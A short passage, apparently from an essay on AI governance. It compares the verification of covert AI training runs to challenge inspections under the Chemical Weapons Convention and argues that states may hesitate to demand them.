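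Someone still has to order the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. A state that suspects covert training might hesitate for the same reasons President Bush was slow to confront Gorbachev, and a training run leaves much less time to act than a weapons programme does.
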